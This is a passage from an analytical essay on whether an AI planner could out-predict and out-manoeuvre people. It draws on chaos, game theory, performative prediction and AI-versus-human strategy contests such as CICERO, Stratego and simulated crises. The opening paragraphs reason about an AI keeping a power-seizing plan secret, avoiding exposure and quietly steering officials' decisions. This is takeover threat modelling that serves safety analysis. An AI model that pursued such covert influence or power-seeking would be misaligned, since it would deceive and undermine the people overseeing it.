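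Relying on feedback is riskier for a planner who must stay secret, because every inquiry or intervention may leave evidence. If each of the 19 corrections in the pinball example had an independent 2 percent chance of exposing a secret plan, the plan would have a 68 percent chance of staying secret. The planner could reduce the risk by intervening less often, but would then need more accurate long-range forecasts. An AI that thousands of officials already used for everyday work might avoid this tradeoff, since it could learn about their intentions and influence their decisions without doing anything unusual.

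Some mistakes are also impossible to correct. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, people would probably shut it down before it could learn from the attempt. But an irreversible plan doesn't always need a long forecast. A cyberattack that disabled its targets within an hour would require accurate predictions for only that hour, and the attacker could wait for a good moment to begin. Chaos is a much greater obstacle to a plan that can't be changed once it starts and whose success depends on how other people react over several years.

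### Long scripts and short forecasts

The strong version of simulation dominance relies on plans of that kind. The earlier calculation of a script's chances assumed that the planner could predict the 20th reaction as accurately as the first. If the events in between are chaotic, accuracy falls with every step, and neither more computing nor better measurement can extend the script very far. A long script could still work if each reaction were almost certain, for example because the law required it. The AI in the tone-of-voice story can't count on reactions that certain, because its plan starts with a slight change in how one person speaks to another.

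Chaos is much less of a problem for the moderate version, because the planner can make short forecasts and revise its plan as it goes. But chaos still limits how much better information helps. An AI whose measurements were a million times as precise as people's could tolerate about 20 more doublings of the error. If errors doubled every month, it could forecast about 20 months further ahead than people, but if they doubled every day, it would gain only about 20 days. There is too little evidence on human affairs to tell which rate is more realistic.

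Greater speed could be worth more. An AI that responded to events within a minute could adjust its plan 10,000 times in the week a government might need to respond once, and each forecast would only have to stay accurate until the next adjustment. But the AI would still have to wait to see how people reacted.

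## When people know they are being predicted

Unlike pinballs, people may change course once they suspect that someone is predicting them, especially if the predictor is an opponent. The fifth assumption behind simulation dominance was that opponents cannot match or evade the prediction. Economists and philosophers have argued about similar questions since long before AI planners existed.

### Holmes and Moriarty

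The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1935 with a scene from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover to escape Professor Moriarty. He expects Moriarty to overtake him in a faster train, so he gets off at a station on the way. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped there too, in which case Holmes should have stayed on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought this chain of reasoning could "never be broken by an act of knowledge", only by an arbitrary decision.

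He and the mathematician John von Neumann gave a solution in their 1944 book on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They scored the four possible outcomes for Holmes, and Moriarty's score is always the reverse:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | −100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | 50 | −100 |

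Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability p. His average score is −100p if Moriarty goes to Dover, and 150p − 100 if Moriarty stops at Canterbury. These scores are equal when p is 0.4, and Holmes then averages −40 whatever Moriarty does. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* works through the same calculation for Moriarty, who should go to Dover with probability 0.6. If both men use these probabilities, there is a 48 percent chance that they end up at the same station and Moriarty kills Holmes.

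Moriarty gains nothing from knowing these probabilities. If he simulated Holmes a billion times, Holmes would go to Dover in about 400 million of the runs, and Moriarty would still do equally well at either station. If Holmes flipped a fair coin instead and Moriarty knew it, Moriarty would always go to Dover, and Holmes's average score would fall to −50.

The solution requires Holmes to have a way to randomise. Glasner (2017) points out in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* that the game has no equilibrium if the two men meet only once and cannot randomise. Holmes could use his watch, and go on to Dover if the second hand was in the first 24 seconds of the minute.

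Randomising does not make the contest fair to Holmes, since −40 is still a bad score. Morgenstern had suggested that Holmes might as well surrender at the station in London. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, replies that Holmes should insist on playing the game out, because he will either die or escape, and his chance of escaping is 52 percent before the journey begins.

### Matching pennies

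The game of matching pennies shows how much a predictor can earn. Two players each show one side of a coin. The predictor wins $1 if the sides match and loses $1 if they don't. A predictor who is right with probability p earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

dollars per round. At 60 percent accuracy, that is 20 cents, and like any small edge, it adds up over many rounds.

If the other player tosses a fair coin, p is one half and the predictor earns nothing. More computing doesn't help, because the toss doesn't depend on anything about the player that the predictor could have modelled. However, the predictor must not be able to work out the results in advance. Many computer programs produce "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, and a predictor who knew both could reproduce them. Always tossing a coin also has a drawback, because the player can't then take advantage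 of the predictor's own habits.

### People are bad at being random

People leave patterns when they choose their moves without a coin. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reviews the evidence from rock-paper-scissors, where the only safe strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time. Some studies find that people play rock slightly too often, though others do not. Researchers have also looked for a tendency to repeat a move that has just won and switch after a loss. In one study, changing the reward for winning changed how often people repeated winning moves, but not how often they switched after losing. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* also found that people played rock too often, and mentions that some participants thought rock was somehow stronger than the other moves.

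A simple program can exploit such habits. It counts what a player has done after each recent sequence of moves, predicts the most common next move and plays the move that beats it. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested programs of this type against 52 people over 300 rounds each. A program that always looked back the same number of moves could beat most people. The number that worked best varied greatly from person to person, so the researchers combined several versions into one program that adapted to its opponent.

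These habits are much harder to exploit in people the program hasn't studied. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) tested predictions of the last throw in 61,335 five-throw sequences, pooled from many players. Assuming that all three moves were equally likely gave an error of 0.8165. Using a table of what had usually followed the same first four throws reduced it only to 0.8120, about half a percent lower. Different people's habits may largely cancel out in pooled data. If so, a planner would need a long record of the particular opponent's choices, and few regulators have made 300 similar decisions.

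People also struggle to predict an opponent that is predicting them. According to *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), they can exploit simple patterns in an opponent's play but adapt poorly to more complex ones. Someone facing a well-informed AI would probably do better to choose moves by rolling dice than to try to outguess it.

### Scriven's argument and the reply to it

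In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a determined person could defeat any predictor without using dice. Suppose an FTC commissioner has to announce a decision on Monday or Tuesday and wants to surprise Google. The argument in Scriven (1965), *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, has three conditions:

1. The commissioner is rational and free to choose either day.
2. She values surprising Google more than any difference between the two days.
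3. She knows what information Google has, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

Suppose Google's information implies that she will choose Monday. She can do the same calculation, so she chooses Tuesday, and the prediction is false. Likewise, if the information implies Tuesday, she chooses Monday. Google's information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

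Google gains nothing by keeping its prediction secret, because the commissioner can work it out for herself. In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Reversing the prediction doesn't help either, however many times Google does it, because the commissioner can copy the whole calculation and do the opposite of the final result.

In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. But the amount each needs depends on how much computing the other does. There could be a predictor powerful enough to finish against any given person, and a person powerful enough to copy any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both can finish against each other.

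A simple model shows why they might not. Suppose it takes k times as much computing to simulate an opponent's thinking as the opponent uses to think. If Google has G units of computing and the commissioner has C, then

Google finishes if G ≥ k × C

the commissioner finishes if C ≥ k × G

Both can hold only if G ≥ k² × G, which is impossible when k is greater than 1. If k is 10, Google has 1,000 units and the commissioner has one, then Google needs 10 units to simulate her, while she would need 10,000 to simulate Google. Google can finish its simulation but she can't finish hers, so Google's prediction is correct. If Google had only five units, neither could finish, and Google would have to guess.

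Simulation dominance assumes that the AI has far more computing power than the person. Scriven's commissioner can defy prediction only if she can keep up with the predictor's calculations, and a person can't keep up with an AI that has a million times as much computing power. Lewis and Richardson's reply therefore defeats what would otherwise be a general proof that simulation dominance is impossible. But they treat randomising, such as tossing a coin, as a separate strategy. It makes a person as unpredictable as the device that makes the choice, even if she can't out-think the AI.

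Their predictor also has perfect information and never makes a mistake. Current models predict individuals so poorly that they would often be wrong about the commissioner even if she did nothing to avoid prediction. She might also have her own AI, which would reduce the imbalance.

Scriven also advised anyone who has secretly acquired good information about an opponent to save it until a lot is at stake, because using it may show the opponent that they have become predictable. An AI planner that won every minor dispute with the FTC would give the agency a good reason to start randomising before the eBay bid.

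### Rational players who never learn to predict

Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games two players never learn to predict each other, however long they play.

In one example, A and B play matching pennies once a day. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. The loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the players showed. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

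Suppose A predicts that B will show tails, so A shows tails too. If B is also good at predicting, B expects this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Since people's tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so on any given day at least one player is making a bad prediction.

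This argument works for players who care only about today's treat. Foster and Young's theorem in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* also covers players who plan ahead. It assumes that they are perfectly rational, learn only from each other's actions, and play a game like matching pennies in which small parts of the payoffs are private. Under these assumptions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. An early version of the paper states that someone mispredicts in almost every round, while the published abstract makes the weaker claim that large errors occur "a positive fraction of the time".

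The theorem is only partly reassuring about AI, because the player who fails to predict the other might always be the person. An AI that could read its opponent's messages would also have more to learn from than their actions. Even if neither player can predict the other's next move, an observer may still find regularities in their average behaviour, which is often enough for the moderate version of simulation dominance.

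The theorem assumes perfectly rational players, so it doesn't cover a person who tosses a coin every day, because a perfectly rational player would almost always slightly prefer one side. The AI would soon learn that this person shows heads half the time. That prediction would be correct in Foster and Young's sense, but it would hardly help the AI win.

### Games in which one player can simulate the other

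Being predictable can also be an advantage. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to find out what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble invest her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it cheats, Bobble takes all $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice expects the AI to cheat, so she refuses and nobody earns anything.

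Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to simulate it, at a cost of $7,000. If she always simulated it, Bobble would never gain by cheating, but then she would be tempted to save the $7,000 and trust Bobble blindly. In the new equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and trusts it blindly otherwise, and Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. Alice earns $16,250 on average and Bobble earns $25,000, so both are better off because Alice can predict the AI.

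Cheaper simulation doesn't make Alice use it more often. If the price fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble would cheat only 1 percent of the time.

The effect depends on the game:

- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the player who can simulate may benefit.
- In some games, simulation helps only the player whose choice it reveals. That player can commit to a tough position, knowing that the other will see it and give way.
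- Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a successful business together, but one of them could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the profits. The potential victim would refuse to join, and there would be no business.

These results assume that only one player can simulate the other, that the simulation is perfect, and that it reveals even the outcomes of random choices. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues drop the last assumption in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), so the simulator learns only the probabilities. If a robot picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, a simulator that learns its next move can win every game, but learning only the probabilities gives no advantage.

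Unpredictable randomness can also destroy trust. In the 2024 version of the investment game, an honest robot makes $20,000 for each side and a dishonest one takes Alice's $100,000. Bob, who owns the robot, could program it to be honest only about 83 percent of the time. Alice would then just break even by trusting it and have no reason to pay for a simulation. She foresees this and walks away, so Bob loses the deal because he can't stop himself from being slightly dishonest. Simulation can help again if Alice can trust him with less money.

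The mathematics applies more naturally to AI agents than to people, because anyone with a copy of an AI can run it on the same problem many times, which nobody can do with a person. If the people an AI planner is trying to predict got hold of a copy of it, they could find it easier to simulate than it finds them.

### A proof that superhuman AI is impossible

The economist Mehmet Ismail took this idea to an extreme. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that no superhuman AI can exist under three assumptions:

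1. Access: people can read the AI's code and know its strategy at every point in the game.
2. Rationality: they choose the best response to that strategy.
3. Freedom of the mind: the AI can't copy a person's brain or reliably predict what the person will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the total prize grows as they continue. In a version with invented payoffs, the player who stops at step k gets k + 1 dollars and the other gets k − 1. At the last step, the player whose turn it is earns more by stopping. The other player should therefore stop one step earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first step, where the first player takes $2 and the second gets nothing. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people ignore this logic, continue for many steps and earn much more.

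An AI that stopped immediately would therefore do worse than an ordinary person. But if the AI moves first and plans to stop at step 11, a person who has read its code will stop at step 10 and get $11, while the AI gets $9. If the AI randomises, the person can still choose the best response to its probabilities. Ismail concludes that the AI either plays worse than average or loses to the person, so it isn't superhuman.

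Much of this depends on Ismail's definition of a superhuman AI. An AI qualifies only if it does better than people in at least one game, never does worse in any game, and never plays a strategy experts would judge below average. The AI in the example fails because it earned $2 less than its opponent, even though it earned $7 more than it would have by stopping immediately. An AI could win every war and merger battle and still fail this test because of a small loss in the centipede game.

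The access assumption is also very demanding. Companies rarely publish their strongest models. Even with a neural network's code, a person would usually have to run the AI to find out what it will do, which could take as much computing as the AI itself uses. The theorem assumes people have the result without doing that computation.

Finally, the third assumption rules out much of what simulation dominance claims, so the theorem doesn't apply if the AI can predict people. Ismail accepts that a superhuman AI might exist if any one of the three assumptions fails, and recommends wide access to AI research and strict rules on digital copies of brains. Wide access has some support from Go, where the program that beat KataGo could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Access to an AI can reveal its weaknesses, but that doesn't prove that every AI has one that people can find in time.

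### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change people's behaviour even if nobody wants to defy it. For example, some voters may switch to the underdog after reading a poll. It might then seem that no published forecast could be correct, since publishing it would change the result.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this doesn't follow. A forecaster can take people's reaction into account and publish the number that will be correct once everyone has read it. Suppose a candidate would get 54 percent of the vote without a forecast, and loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50. If the forecast is P, the result is

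54 − 0.5 × (P − 50)

A forecast of 54 percent would produce a result of 52 percent, but a forecast of 52.7 percent would produce exactly that result. At least one forecast that matches its own result exists as long as the result changes smoothly with the forecast and both stay between 0 and 100 percent.

Scriven objected that people's reactions may not be smooth. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent, but 4 percent of all voters will desert her as soon as a forecast says she will win. She then gets 48 percent and loses, but if the forecast says she will lose, she gets 52 percent and wins, so no published forecast of the winner can be right. The forecaster also has to know how people would have voted and how they will react to the forecast. A voter with the same information might be able to make the forecast wrong deliberately.

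Forecasters who don't know how people will react can try to learn from experience. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for models whose predictions change the data being predicted. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable forecast if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model and some technical conditions hold.

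In the election example, whether repeated forecasts become accurate depends on how strongly voters react to them. If the forecaster always publishes the previous result in a series of otherwise identical elections, the forecasts go from 54 to 52, 53 and 52.5, and soon settle near 52.7. If voters react three times as strongly, the forecasts go from 54 to 48, 57 and 43.5, and the errors keep growing. A correct forecast of 51.6 still exists, but this method never reaches it. Players who keep adjusting to each other can fail to settle down for similar reasons, as in the chaotic learning models.

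Past data can also mislead a planner once it acts on them. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments' use of statistical models to compare economic policies, because the patterns in those models partly reflected what people expected under the old policy, and a new policy would change those expectations. For example, if unemployment had usually been low when inflation was high, a government might try to create jobs by raising inflation. But once workers expected higher prices, they would demand higher wages, and the old pattern would no longer hold.

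The Lucas critique applies to mega-Sundar. Suppose it finds that the FTC has rarely sued companies that offered to sell a subsidiary, and starts attaching a token sale to every bid. The agency would soon stop treating such offers as a sign of good faith. A better model of people would represent what the FTC wants and how it would interpret the new bids. Such a model is much harder to learn than a pattern in past decisions, and the best way to test it is to make the bids.

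### What institutions can do

Institutions can keep their individual choices unpredictable by randomising, even if everyone knows the odds. Suppose a tax authority announces that it will audit a quarter of all returns at random. Cheating saves a taxpayer $10,000, but costs $40,000 if the authority audits that return. On average, a cheat loses

0.25 × $40,000 − 0.75 × $10,000 = $2,500

A taxpayer with a perfect model of the authority would therefore choose to be honest. The authority only has to keep secret which returns it has selected. Security services use the same principle. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols.

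Randomising works better with more options. In Scriven's example, an attacker chooses which city to bomb, and the defender can protect only one city well, with a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker chooses at random, the defence succeeds 37.5 percent of the time with two cities and 15 percent of the time with five. Defenders can also use this, for example by having more possible patrol routes or backup systems than an attacker can prepare for.

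But many institutions can't make their main decisions by lottery. Courts expect the FTC to give reasons for a lawsuit and to treat similar companies alike. In such cases, an agency can commit to a rule that works even if everyone can predict it. In the earlier eBay example, a successful bid was worth $10 billion without a concession and $8 billion with one, and a lawsuit cost $2 billion. If the FTC always sues over plain bids and always accepts the concession, and Google predicts this perfectly, Google will offer the concession, which is what the agency wants. If Google were unsure whether the FTC would sue, it might make a plain bid, which is worth more on average than a bid with the concession if the chance of a lawsuit is below one in six.

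Predictability does no harm here because the rule leaves Google no better option, but it becomes dangerous when a rule has a loophole. If the FTC automatically approved every deal below a certain market share, a planner could test a million ways to define the market or split up the purchase until one met the limit on paper. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing the rule but choosing at random which deals to examine more closely, and by keeping the power to change the rule when companies abuse it.

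Neither approach helps much against an opponent with a large advantage of another kind. Holmes played perfectly and still had a 48 percent chance of dying, because Moriarty's position was stronger. AI planners can also randomise. AI has beaten professionals at poker, where a player who never bluffs at random is easy to exploit.

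## Contests of strategy between AI and people

Computers have beaten people at many games, but most games lack the things that make people hard to out-plan, such as negotiation, secrets and results that take years to arrive. A few contests have included one or more of these.

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control more than half of the 34 "supply centres" on a map of Europe. Before each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and can promise each other anything. They then all choose their moves at once, so a player whose ally has lied finds out too late to respond that turn.

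In 2022 Meta introduced CICERO, the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy about as well as good human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why AlphaGo Zero's method of learning only from games against itself would not have worked. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play can produce a strategy that no opponent beats on average. This guarantee disappears when players can help each other, because a program that practises with copies of itself may develop habits that people don't share. Drivers who learned only from each other, for example, might all keep to the left, which would be dangerous in a country where people keep to the right.

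*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA, a program that was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, played the seven-player game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that even unlimited computing power would not guarantee good play with people, so a planner in such a game needs data about them.

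CICERO's developers had records of 125,261 online games, including 12.9 million messages between players. They trained a model to imitate those players, but imitation alone was unreliable because the model learned false connections between what people said and what they did. So CICERO assumed that people mostly follow human habits but depart from them when they have enough to gain. It predicted that a player would choose action a with a probability proportional to

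τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

τ(a) is the probability from the imitation model, given the conversation so far. Q(a) is the action's expected value to that player, and λ sets how strongly habit outweighs self-interest.

Suppose the imitation model gives England a 10 percent chance of betraying France, and betrayal would be worth 0.3 more to England than loyalty. The predicted chance of betrayal is 13 percent with λ at 1 and 69 percent with λ at 0.1. Since each action's value depends on what the other players do, CICERO repeated the calculation many times and averaged the results.

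CICERO then sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and chose the move that did best against them, with a slight preference for keeping its word. It also simulated how the other players would respond to each message it drafted, and discarded the draft if the result was worse for CICERO. This is a small-scale example of simulation dominance, and it helped a little. In 127 test situations, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to the ones it rejected 62 percent of the time.

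CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3 percent. It finished second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, so it was very good but not superhuman. One player suspected that one of its accounts was a bot, but nobody else seems to have suspected it.

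CICERO considered how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect the relationship later in the game. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which left people little time to question CICERO's occasional contradictions. Its model of human players was built from records of 125,261 games of Diplomacy, and nobody has records of that many takeover battles.

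### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego resembles chess, but players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces until those pieces fight. Each player can arrange their 40 pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em poker. Search methods that worked for poker require too much computation when so much information is hidden.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program probably cost $3 million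 to $4.5 million to train, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

Before each move, Ataraxos guesses several possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It plays each candidate move forward from those arrangements, using its own neural network to choose the moves for both sides. It then somewhat increases the probability of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. In the match, it ran 1,000 rollouts of 40 moves each in about 1.26 seconds.

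Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributed:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| 200 rollouts, 10 moves deep | 2,169 |
| 1,000 rollouts, 40 moves deep | 2,218 |
| Same, but assuming the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random | 2,148 |
| Same, but with no penalty for departing from the network's original choices | 1,733 |

The last row shows that search can make a planner worse. The rollouts simulate an opponent who plays like Ataraxos. Without the penalty, the search finds moves that exploit the quirks of this simulated opponent but fail against anyone else. CICERO's developers had also found that search must be kept close to a reference, but they used a model of human play, while Ataraxos uses what it learned in its own training.

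With the penalty, search clearly helps, even against a person. In Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game, Niemeijer lost a 50-game series to the network without search by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. He then lost a second series to the network with search by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style.

Ataraxos shows that a good planner can beat people even when information is hidden. But it won by playing a strong, unpredictable strategy that would work against almost anyone, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and not by modelling Niemeijer. Twenty games also gave him little time to find a blind spot like the one in KataGo.

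*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with unusually large bets that top players didn't use at the time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using four graphics chips for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won 26 and 36 percent of their games, so a superhuman planner can have a reliable advantage without winning every time.

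Sokota and colleagues expect their method to work for problems that have fast, accurate simulators. Their Stratego simulator runs millions of moves a second and applies the rules exactly. A simulated committee discussion takes 20 minutes, and nobody knows how accurate it is.

### Picking successful ventures

Business has no such simulator, but researchers can compare how well people and AI judge plans before the results are known. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde did this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) with 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected and published all the forecasts in late 2025, while the fundraising was still under way, so no model could have seen the results in its training data.

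The language models, managers and investors all read the same anonymous project summaries, each about 500 words long. The models compared every pair of projects twice and chose the one they predicted would raise more money. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without computers.

The table compares the best model with the people. The last column is the amount raised by a forecaster's top five picks, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised:

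| Forecaster | Correlation with true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The models were better at ranking the projects, but the managers found the big successes about as well as the best models did. The managers' mistakes were mostly about projects that raised little money. One project raised $481,926, about 36 percent of the total for all 30, so an investor's returns would depend heavily on whether they picked it.

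Some of Gemini's lead was probably luck, because it was the best of about 20 models and the test covered only 30 projects. Its lead over the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). However, several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was not just luck. In a second test, which used 26 other projects and did not include people, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but most of the leading models did well again.

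A planner that could judge its own strategies this well would have a large advantage. By the earlier formula for normally distributed values, a planner choosing among 1,000 plans gains 2.4 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 1.5 at a correlation of 0.45. But 30 unrelated gadgets differ much more than 1,000 versions of the same merger bid, so they should be easier to rank. Kickstarter backers also don't change their behaviour to frustrate a forecaster. Csaszar and colleagues say future tests should include competitors and regulators who react.

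### Running a simulated company

Business simulations test a model on a series of decisions in which earlier choices affect later ones. In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues asked students and bank executives to run a car company in a simulation of the US market. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that 344 people took part. They had to maximise the company's value for as long as possible without being fired by a virtual board. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same task and compared it with the two best students and two of the executives.

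GPT-4o did better than these four people on almost every measure, including profit and market share. But the board fired it sooner than the students, according to the researchers' article, *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (The Lowdown Blog, 2024). After a run of early successes, GPT-4o kept pushing for growth and profit until a shock modelled on the COVID-19 pandemic hit demand and supply. The students had kept less stock and avoided rigid contracts, so they could adjust. The board also fired the executives sooner than the students, for much the same reason.

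Comparing one model with four people can't establish which is better at strategy. The researchers' company, Strategize.inc, built the game and is developing similar simulations for businesses and governments. Still, GPT-4o's failure fits the earlier argument about robust plans, because its strategy was excellent if the market stayed the same but left it unprotected when the market changed.

Allen and McDonald (2026) ran a larger comparison in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, using Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery company for eight years and divides a small research budget between an established battery, which brings in 80 percent of revenue, and a new technology. The new technology needs several years of investment before it pays off, while sales of the established battery start to fall around the fourth year.

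Allen and McDonald compared 34 language models with 249 MBA students. They changed the names of the company and its products so the models could not recall published advice about the game. Their composite score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology.

Successive models improved for about two years and then got worse. Several from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, and OpenAI's small o3-mini scored highest. But the newer and generally more capable GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the students. They earned high profits from the old battery and invested too little in its replacement. In one run, GPT-5 decided to "pause all" research into the new technology because of its long lead times.

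The newer models did slightly better when the instructions stressed the new technology, but still worse than the best earlier models did without that hint. They also made the same mistake in an easier version where the player can't be fired. Csaszar and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language models outperform people in strategic simulations, but that is true of only some models.

The students had an advantage because their course covered this kind of dilemma. The score also depends on the weight given to future growth, and the models weren't told which goal to pursue. Newer models may have overcome the weakness. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model that is better at mathematics and science is also a better strategist.

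Each year, these models read the latest results and wrote down one set of decisions, without searching through possible futures as mega-Sundar would. Back Bay Battery always gives the same result for the same decisions. A planner with its own copy could therefore try thousands of eight-year plans and pick the best, but a real company has no copy of its market to test plans on.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

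In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models had to predict an opponent that was also predicting them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal, which could be a lie, and an action. Both sides acted at the same time, and accidents occasionally made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

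The winner depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

These percentages come from only 12 games per model against the other two, but the reversal is large. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended games and became much more aggressive when it faced defeat at a deadline. An opponent that had studied only its open-ended games would have dangerously underestimated its aggression in games with a deadline.

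All the players were language models, so the tournament can't show whether AI would out-plan human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to how the researchers described the scenario. They also failed to represent how different kinds of opponents would behave.

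### A planner against people with AI tools

Most of these contests compare AI with people who have no AI of their own. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that people will use AI too. To judge whether AI could take control from humanity, they proposed instead comparing an AI that pursues its own long-term strategy with people who set their own strategy with help from short-term AI.

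For Barak and Edelman, a short-term goal produces something that others can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, takes years, involves many people and is hard to evaluate until someone has carried it out. They imagine a competition between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm run entirely by AI.

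The AI firm could dominate only if long-term goals made AI much more powerful in several important fields. Barak and Edelman doubt this, mainly because they expect additional intelligence to help less as the horizon lengthens. A sophisticated forecaster can do much better than a simple rule over a few days or weeks, but uncertainty grows with the horizon until even the best forecaster can only match the rule. AI should therefore have its largest advantage in tasks of moderate length, where people could use it as a tool.

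Barak and Edelman also distinguish two ways of using AI at the top of a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains them in terms that people can check, such as a larger market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that makes sense only after examining an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess. The board would have to follow that strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work in the real world, because too many unpredictable events would interrupt them.

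As further evidence, they use data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests when they entered the army:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
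| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors scored higher than mayors or chief executives, although the heads of large companies earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

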